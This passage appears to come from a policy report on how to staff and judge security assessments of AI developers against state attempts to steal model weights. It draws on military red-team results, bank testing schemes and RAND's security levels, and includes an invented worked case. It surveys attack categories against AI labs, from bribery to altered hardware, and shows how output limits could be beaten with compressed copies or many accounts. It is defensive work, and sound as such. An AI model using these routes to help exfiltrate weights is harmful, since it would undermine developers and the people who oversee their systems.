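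The evidence that skill matters is less direct. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that military networks with current updates and correct settings could usually withstand red teams using limited techniques. Teams using more advanced techniques still got past the outer defences and worked undetected for long periods. A tester who knew only the limited techniques would therefore have passed networks that a better tester could enter. However, planners partly chose the level of technique in these tests, since a team may hold back to imitate a weaker attacker. The finding therefore shows that the level of attack changes the result, but not how much experience a tester needs to reach each level.

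The causes also affect one another. In fiscal 2021 DOT&E paid for long-running operations at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators that the work was "more 'part-time' than persistent". Overwork also kept testers from developing new tools or learning new methods, and it may have encouraged some to leave.

On this evidence, lack of experience was probably a large part of the problem at the advanced level, but short tests and restrictive rules would have weakened the results even with excellent testers. More money could have narrowed most of the gaps, though the shortage of experienced people only slowly, because an operator takes years to train. An AI developer can give its testers more time and freer rules as soon as its managers agree.

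AI may help testers most with tools. In 2018, DOT&E already hoped that automated attacks would ease the load on its red teams, and current models can write exploits that few of those testers could have written. But the models don't make commanders more willing to lose a network during an exercise.

### What a failed attack proves

When a red team breaks into a network, its level of experience hardly matters, because a top-tier state could almost certainly break in too. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that teams working at the moderate level or below routinely got into military networks and stayed undetected, which was enough to show that those networks were unsafe.

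A failed attack is harder to interpret. In fiscal 2022, at least two of the military's major commands had headquarters networks that red teams could not get into, or could not move around in after being given access. DOT&E credited the staff with strengthening their defences, and other observations support that. But the same chapter described a large gap between the red teams and advanced attackers, so a better attacker might have succeeded even if the defences had improved.

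A simple calculation shows how much the testers' ability can matter. **The numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration.** Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a top-tier state could break into a network. If it could, an experienced team would succeed in 80 percent of tests and a moderate team in 20 percent. If the state couldn't, neither team would succeed. The chance that the state could still get in after a team has failed is:

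- For the experienced team: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = about 17 percent
- For the moderate team: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = about 44 percent

The experienced team's failure is substantial reassurance, while the moderate team's failure barely changes the starting estimate. If the tests were independent, seven failures by moderate teams would be about as reassuring as one by the experienced team, but teams with similar training tend to miss the same things.

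DOT&E's reports don't provide real values for this calculation. Measuring them would require two teams with different experience to attack copies of the same network, with the same time and rules, and DOT&E has published no such comparison. Its yearly results cover different networks, teams and exercises. The intelligence about foreign attackers is also secret, so outsiders can't check the standard the office used to measure its teams.

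DOT&E also has an interest in the conclusion, because it asks for more people and money in most of these chapters, and a widening gap supports both requests. But it also reported findings that weakened its case, such as the commands that kept its red teams out. Its complaints about skill are specific, and admitting that it can no longer use several certified teams does little to make the office look effective.

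### What banks' testers must show

Financial regulators have tried to solve some of these problems with rules. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test whether important banks and other financial firms could withstand realistic attacks. The European Central Bank published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both schemes, one provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and testers then use its findings to attack the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intruder.

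CBEST requires approved providers. The industry body CREST accredits them, and its exams include one for people who manage simulated attacks and another for the specialists who carry them out. The EU made tests of this kind compulsory for selected financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Detailed rules adopted that year set minimum standards for external testers:

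| Subject | EU minimum for external testers |
|---|---|
| Team manager | Five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming |
| Other testers | At least two people, each with two years' experience |
| Earlier work | Five references from previous assignments |
| Length of the active attack | 12 weeks |

These rules address several of the gaps DOT&E found. Twelve weeks is at least six times as long as a typical military exercise, and the separate study of likely attackers gives the testers a basis for planning a whole campaign. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an employee's account, to test the defences further inside. This saves time, but the firm doesn't learn whether a state could have got that far without help. Twelve weeks is also only about a fifth of the BRICKSTORM attackers' average stay.

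The rules on experience set a much lower standard than an AI developer would need for a claim about OC5. A manager who has tested banks for five years can qualify without having worked for a state or investigated a state intrusion. Regulators can easily check years and references, but these are weak evidence of top-tier skill, since a tester can spend five years repeating familiar attacks. The rules may be adequate for banks, many of which worry at least as much about organised crime as about the most capable states.

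Neither scheme sets out how many people are good enough to imitate a top-tier state. CREST lists accredited companies, but a company may depend on one or two qualified people who can't lead several tests at once. The EU's rules contain the nearest thing to an official view on supply. They let a firm, in exceptional circumstances, hire testers who don't meet every requirement if it takes steps to reduce the risk and records those steps. Regulators evidently expected that some firms might not find fully qualified testers, though the exception doesn't show how often that happens.

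### Why RAND's experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of model weights largely agreed about weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 would stop, but they disagreed sharply about top-tier attackers. Their views ranged from SL3 being enough against everyone to no system seriously hindering the most capable states. RAND designed SL3 to stop only criminal groups and insiders, and if the second view is right, even SL5 would fail.

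Inexperience could explain much of the disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed, since many of them had probably never seen a top-tier operation from the inside. People without that experience have to extrapolate from the attacks they know. A defender who has kept criminals out for years may expect the same controls to work against a state, while someone who has heard of remarkable secret operations may assume that states can do anything. If inexperience were the main cause, experts with direct experience should agree much more closely with one another. We can't check whether they do, because RAND published the range of opinions without matching them to the experts' backgrounds.

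Secrecy makes such disagreements hard to resolve, because a former operator often can't demonstrate the attack they have in mind, and a sceptical colleague has no good reason to change their mind without seeing it. DOT&E found that secrecy can also hinder people with clearances. Its own assessment teams were limited in what they could imitate because intelligence about advanced adversaries was highly classified.

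But even people with access to secrets are uncertain. DOT&E works with US intelligence agencies and sends red teams into military networks every year, yet in 2022 it still had only limited data on how American forces would cope with an advanced attacker. SL5 is more uncertain, because no developer had such defences at the time of RAND's study, so nobody could have watched a top-tier state attack them. Two former operators with the same secret knowledge could reasonably disagree about how such an attack would end, because that would depend on the state's patience, the developer's staff and luck.

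Some of the experts may also have been answering different questions, and each could be right about the case they had in mind. An expert who says that SL3 is enough may mean that most states would give up and look for an easier target, while one who says that no system is a serious hurdle may be thinking of a state that has made the weights its highest priority and is prepared to spend years recruiting an employee.

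Missing knowledge and secrecy probably explain why the opinions were so far apart. If everyone could share what they know, the most extreme views might disappear, but experts would still disagree about defences that no one has tested. RAND's feasibility scores are therefore a poor guide, because they roughly give the middle of such a range. A moderate score for a top-tier attack may mean that one expert thinks it would almost never work and another thinks it almost always would.

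## How to staff and judge a security assessment of an AI developer

A weak team's failure to break in proves little, so whoever commissions an assessment should decide, before hiring anyone, what the team must be able to judge. The procedure is to define the claim being assessed, match possible attacks to kinds of expertise, check the candidates, choose the methods, and report what nobody on the team could judge. It draws on evidence from earlier sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

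### Fix the claim

"Secure against nation states" could mean either OC4 or OC5, so anyone making the claim must specify the level and the asset it covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its model weights and only level 2 for its research ideas. An assessor who confirms the level for the weights should not let the developer advertise it as the level for the whole company.

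The weights also exist in more than one place. RAND considered five settings: training, research on large models, the developer's own use, the service offered to the public, and installations run by another organisation. Guarding the training cluster well does little to protect the weights if a customer keeps a copy on an ordinary server.

The claim also needs to specify a time period, because the feasibility scores in RAND's study each apply to a single operation. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a developer faces ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

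For each security level, RAND gives a definition and a benchmark, which is a list of the measures its experts thought a developer would need at a minimum. A careful auditor can use the list to check a developer's claim that it has adopted the SL4 measures, but judging a prediction that it would stop most OC4 operations takes people who know such operations. RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a complete standard. An assessment is going wrong if the developer starts by making the prediction and later asks the team to check only the list.

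Finally, the claim should specify which governments it covers. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. A developer has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

### Match the attacks to people

The nine categories of attack in the 2024 study can serve as a list of the expertise to hire for. The right-hand column suggests who is likely to understand each one.

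| Category of attack | Example | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Using a zero-day | Exploit developer |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking an employee, then gaining further rights | Former operator or incident responder |
| Undermining access control | A deliberate weakness in an encryption method | Cryptographer and exploit developer |
| Going around the main defences | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | Former operator with an engineer who knows the system |
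| Weaknesses particular to AI | A flaw in machine-learning software | AI infrastructure engineer with security experience |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up electronic emissions | Hardware or radio engineer |
| Physical entry | Planting a device in a data centre | Physical penetration tester |
| Suppliers | Altered equipment or code | Supply-chain investigator |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate | Former recruiter of sources or counterintelligence investigator |

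The list needs two more rows, one for staying hidden and one for planning a whole campaign. RAND acknowledges that scoring attack vectors one at a time does not account for an attacker's skill in combining them.

For each row, the head of the team should name the best-placed person and record whether their experience comes from state intrusions, ordinary commercial work, or reading. If that person has only read about the subject, the team has a gap there. Three excellent exploit developers can't make up for having nobody who understands bribery. The head of the team should also be suspicious if one name fills most of the rows, because compartmentation makes such broad experience rare.

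### What a specialist in criminal attacks would miss

RAND considered eight of the 38 attack vectors feasible only for OC4 or OC5. These should have separate lines in this coverage table, because an assessor who has dealt only with criminals has probably never had to look for them.

Some well-known operations show how far a state's methods can differ from a criminal's, although they don't correspond one to one with the eight vectors. On attacks through suppliers, RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and could read messages that foreign governments sent with them. An assessor used to criminals would check a supplier's reputation and its product's known flaws, but Crypto AG had a good reputation for decades.

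RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET that covers 15 years of state efforts to reach networks with no outside connection. Someone who knows only criminal attacks might assume such a network is safe.

An assessor needs to know more than the eight vectors, because a state may also be much better than criminals at a method they both use, such as exploiting zero-days. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain state tools or assumed they were infeasible, so seniority is not enough to qualify an assessor. If an assessor dismisses a method as unrealistic, the head of the team should ask who has ever studied it.

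An OC4 operation will normally use the easiest method that works, so an assessment should still look first at forgotten copies and stolen passwords, and should not spend most of its budget on exotic attacks.

### What RAND asks of the staff

The benchmarks include staffing requirements for outside testers and for the developer's own security team. Each level adds to the levels below it.

| Level | Outside testers | Developer's own security team |
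|---|---|---|
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | An elite external team that can imitate the relevant attacker | At least 24 people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger; at least one with hands-on experience of state-level intrusions |
| SL4 | A red team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services | About 100 people or more; at least ten with such experience, covering both attack and defence |
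| SL5 | Probable help from the national security community to reach the level at all | The SL4 team, and an active search for crucial zero-days |

At SL3, RAND also wants the outside team to have substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials so it can test what an insider could do. RAND suggests recruiting from places such as Google's Project Zero and the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft products. Recruits from these places may be superb at finding flaws but may never have worked as operators. A team can therefore qualify as "elite" and still have large gaps in its coverage table.

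The SL4 requirement is closer to the relevant expertise, but "dealing with" foreign intelligence services could mean investigating them, defending a network against them or competing with them in a state service. The contract should specify which of these kinds of experience the assessors need.

The numbers are also rough. A developer with 5,000 employees would already need 250 security staff at SL3, so the figure of about 100 at SL4 adds nothing for a company that large. The requirement for ten experienced people matters more. If several developers each hire ten, they will take a noticeable share of a pool that may contain only a few hundred suitable people, and the people they hire will no longer be independent.

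### Check experience without asking for secrets

A former operator usually can't describe the operations they worked on, and their former agency will rarely confirm any. An assessor can still learn a good deal from the candidate's role, dates and references, and from how they work through an invented problem.

Candidates should describe their role at the agency in general terms that it has approved for release. The interviewer only needs to know whether they wrote exploits, operated inside networks, studied targets or planned campaigns. Pressing for the names of targets or tools could lead a candidate to break the law. A candidate who volunteers secrets to impress the interviewer should not get the job, since they may be equally careless with the developer's secrets.

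The interviewer should ask when the candidate began working without supervision and when they last did the work, because someone with a certificate may have six years of experience in operations or almost none. The interviewer should also ask how the candidate has kept up with cloud systems and current security software since leaving.

A former supervisor can often say, without discussing any operation, whether the candidate worked alone or led others. At least one reference should come from outside the candidate's current company, because colleagues there may profit from the contract. A client's reference or a published investigation may be better evidence about an incident responder than a reference from a friend.

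The most informative test is probably a design problem about an invented company. The interviewer briefly describes the company and asks how a state might spend a year trying to steal one valuable file. The candidate must ask for each further detail and explain why they want it. Halfway through, the interviewer changes the situation, for example by saying the defenders have reset every administrator's password.

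Two people should mark the answers separately, then compare notes. They can look at what the candidate asked about first, how many routes the candidate considered, which alarms worried them and when they would have given up. A candidate who answers every obstacle with another zero-day has shown little judgement. A candidate who says that a state can always get in is not useful either, because they would give a good defence and a bad one the same mark.

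The interviewer should first try the problem on a few good commercial testers who have no state experience. If they do as well as the former operators, the problem doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Hahn and colleagues did not show that their similar exercise for students predicts performance at work, so the interviewer should weigh the result alongside the other evidence.

### Can good engineers judge the design alone?

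Some people would say this search for former operators is unnecessary. If a system has few entrances and data can't leave it quickly, a good engineer can see that it is secure without knowing how a particular state would attack it. Mark Dowd, a well-known exploit developer cited by RAND, has made an argument that supports this view. He argued that when an attacker keeps trying, the real weakness is everything the attacker can reach, and the particular bug hardly matters.

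Engineers can judge the limit on outgoing data, for example. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to cap all data leaving the weights' storage location at perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a model of 1,000 gigabytes (GB), that is 50 GB a year, so a thief would seem to need 20 years to copy all the weights.

The table is based on an original that uses 16 bits per weight. However, RAND warns that a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight may work well enough, and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

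| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 20 years |
| A compressed copy | 250 GB | 5 years |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 62.5 GB | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The allowance would fall to 5 GB a year, and even the smallest theft in the table would take more than 12 years. Assessors can do these calculations without experience of breaking into networks.

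The result still depends on assumptions about the attacker. One arrangement RAND suggests for SL3 gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need about 21 years to copy 250 GB. A thief with all 50 would need five months, unless the developer also set a low limit on their combined output, as RAND recommends. A good engineer may well notice this, but someone who has taken over many accounts for a living is more likely to ask about it at once. The calculation also fails if an employee can take a disk out of the building, or if a second copy is stored somewhere without the limit.

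So the objection is right about much of the work. Engineers can reject a bad design and calculate physical limits. They know their own systems better than any former operator does, and they are much easier to find. But a prediction that a design would stop most OC4 operations depends on assumptions, and the engineers may not know which of them a state would attack.

It makes sense for the engineers to review the design first and write down every assumption its security depends on, such as "no other copy exists" or "these two administrators would not work together". People with state experience, who are scarcer, then try to break those assumptions. This may take them days, whereas a full review could take months.

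### Red teams and government help

A design review can cover attack methods that nobody may lawfully test, including extortion. A red team can show whether staff follow the rules when they are busy, which a design review can't. The red team should focus on the questions the design review left open, and it should have enough time and freedom to avoid the shortfalls of military exercises.

RAND asks developers at SL4 to let a team start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Developers should also run software there that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. Neither test requires the team to break in from outside, so even a team without top-tier exploits can learn something about the last barriers around the weights.

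RAND also expects an SL4 system to have four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Testers should attack each layer separately, and the system fails the assessment if any layer fails. If the developer allows only a single attack from outside, a strong first layer may keep testers from discovering that the other three are weak.

Classified government help is worth seeking when the remaining doubts are about secret methods or employees' backgrounds. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving developers more access to the government's penetration testing and personnel vetting in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of American security rules. Of the three possible enforcement systems they describe, only the one run under a new law includes independent government penetration tests. The other two, one tied to federal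 contracts and one run by industry, rely on third-party assessors.

A government test has drawbacks for an assessor who has to publish a judgement, because the testers may be unable to explain a failure and the agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret for its own use. The assessor should at least obtain a statement, cleared for release, of which systems the government team tested, when, and for how long, since "the government has looked at it" is too vague to support a claim.

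For SL5, some government involvement may be unavoidable. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of private vetting. The top grades include interviews with the employee and people who know them. They call this the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough.

### Who does this work now

Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra, is one of the few companies that specialise in AI security. It sells red-teaming, model evaluation, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the 2024 study, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The company therefore helped to write the scale and sells assessments of the developers that use it, which gives it rare knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in the result.

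Irregular has been open about this conflict of interest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking of the most useful work in AI security, which more than 20 leaders and experts helped to produce. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and assessment and auditing protocols ranked seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and they disclose that such recommendations could enlarge the company's market and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND sent the disclosure to independent reviewers. The ranking is still fair evidence that people in the field consider the rules for such assessments unfinished.

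The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, develops standards. Its core staff lead about 100 technical contributors from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means they must order buildings and hardware years earlier. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is useful to a design reviewer because it turns a general goal into specific controls, such as an isolated network for research and separate enclosures for the weights.

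But the draft makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting secure facilities. An outside assessor would have to check that decision, preferably with someone who has worked in similar government facilities.

Government institutes such as the UK's AISI do related work. AISI tests what AI models can attack, and its exercise against a copy of its own platform is a good example for developers to follow. But neither is a published judgement of how well a developer would withstand an attack by a state.

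Laws may bring these assessors more work. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. It did not require them to let an outside team test their security, so a developer could comply without the kind of assessment described here.

### The same advisers

Some of the same people publicly advise on more than one of these standards. RAND named 18 advisers in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues named 19 in their draft. Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables are on both lists. The draft describes Bolina as a former security chief of Google DeepMind, Clinton as Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, and Venables as a former security chief of Google Cloud. All three have therefore protected an AI developer or a company closely tied to one.

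Five of the draft's 19 advisers work for developers (four at Anthropic and one at OpenAI), and two work for Irregular. Rob Joyce is the only one listed with a post at an agency known for hacking. The 2024 list includes at least two other former senior NSA officials, Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger. Bolina also co-wrote the paper by Gekker and colleagues, in which Venables is thanked.

These publications are therefore not fully independent, and an assessor shouldn't count them as separate confirmations of the same threat model. People who work for developers may know best which measures are practical but also have a reason to prefer cheaper ones. It would be sensible to include at least one assessor who helped with none of the publications.

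We can't use the overlap to estimate how many experts exist. Biologists sometimes estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Their formula would give 18 × 19 ÷ 3, or 114 people, but it requires random samples, and these advisers were invited, probably through some of the same contacts. Many are experts in AI or policy, not intrusion. Both publications also had unnamed contributors, and the draft's list was unfinished.

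The lists also don't show that the advisers lack experience. The draft gives only one job for most of them, so it could easily omit ten years in a state service. Both publications make clear that advisers don't necessarily agree with the result.

### A worked case: six assessors and a claim of SL4

**The developer, the assessors and the results in this example are invented.** The developer announces that it has reached SL4. When the head of the assessment team asks what this covers, the developer makes a narrower claim, that for the next year it would stop most OC4 operations by foreign states from copying its current model's weights from the training cluster or the public service. The claim doesn't cover research ideas or a copy of the weights held by a business partner.

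Six people are available:

- An exploit developer who spent nine years at a government supplier
- A former operator who left a friendly state's service in 2021 after six years
- An incident responder who has investigated seven state intrusions, and whose employer sells the developer its security software
- An engineer who has run AI training clusters for eight years
- A tester who breaks into banks' offices and data centres with their permission
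- A university researcher who studies how computer chips leak information

It looks like a strong team, since half its members have experience of state intrusions. The coverage table shows where that experience stops.

| Subject | Best-placed assessor | Source of experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Exploit developer | State work | None serious |
| Stolen credentials | Former operator, responder | State work | None serious |
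| Undermining access control | Exploit developer | State work, on coding errors | Deliberately weakened encryption |
| Going around the main defences | Former operator, cluster engineer | State work | None serious |
| Weaknesses particular to AI | Cluster engineer | Commercial work | Nobody has seen a state use them |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Chip researcher | Laboratory | Wiretaps and isolated networks |
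| Physical entry | Building tester | Commercial work | Secret entry by an intelligence service |
| Suppliers | Responder | State cases, on software and services | Altered hardware |
| Human intelligence | Nobody | None | The whole category |
| Staying hidden | Former operator, responder | State work | The responder can't fairly judge the employer's product |
| Planning a campaign | Former operator | State work | Other services' methods |

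The team has good coverage in three of the nine categories of attack and partial coverage in two, access control and suppliers. It has only commercial or laboratory experience in another three, and nobody for human intelligence. If there is money for a seventh person, that person should be a counterintelligence investigator, because the experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The building tester, who has talked his way past many receptionists, offers to cover human intelligence, but the head of the team declines because fooling a receptionist is very different from recruiting an engineer over two years.

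No investigator is free in time, so the six go ahead without one. They review the design for three weeks and attack for twelve, starting with an employee's account and then testing each of the four layers separately. They fail to copy the weights, but they find that the developer set its limit on outgoing data according to the weights' full size, and recommend cutting the limit to a tenth.

The developer's press office proposes to write that "a team including former state hackers attacked for twelve weeks and failed". Every word would be true, but readers would assume that the team had tested everything a state might do. An honest finding would put the gaps beside the result:

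> We tried for twelve weeks to copy the current model's weights from the training cluster and the public service, and failed. Our evidence supports the developer's claim for attacks that use software flaws, stolen passwords or mistakes in the system's setup. We have weaker evidence about physical entry, electronic emissions and attacks particular to AI, because none of us has seen a state use them. Nobody on the team could judge whether a state could recruit an employee, alter hardware before delivery, tap the cables, reach isolated parts of the network or exploit deliberately weakened encryption. An OC4 operation could use any of these methods, so we cannot confirm that the developer has reached SL4.

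The full report should say what would close each gap, for example a review by a counterintelligence investigator or a government inspection of the hardware. Where the assessors disagree, it should give each view and the experience it is based on. The contract should let the team publish the finding in full and object publicly if the developer quotes only its first sentence.
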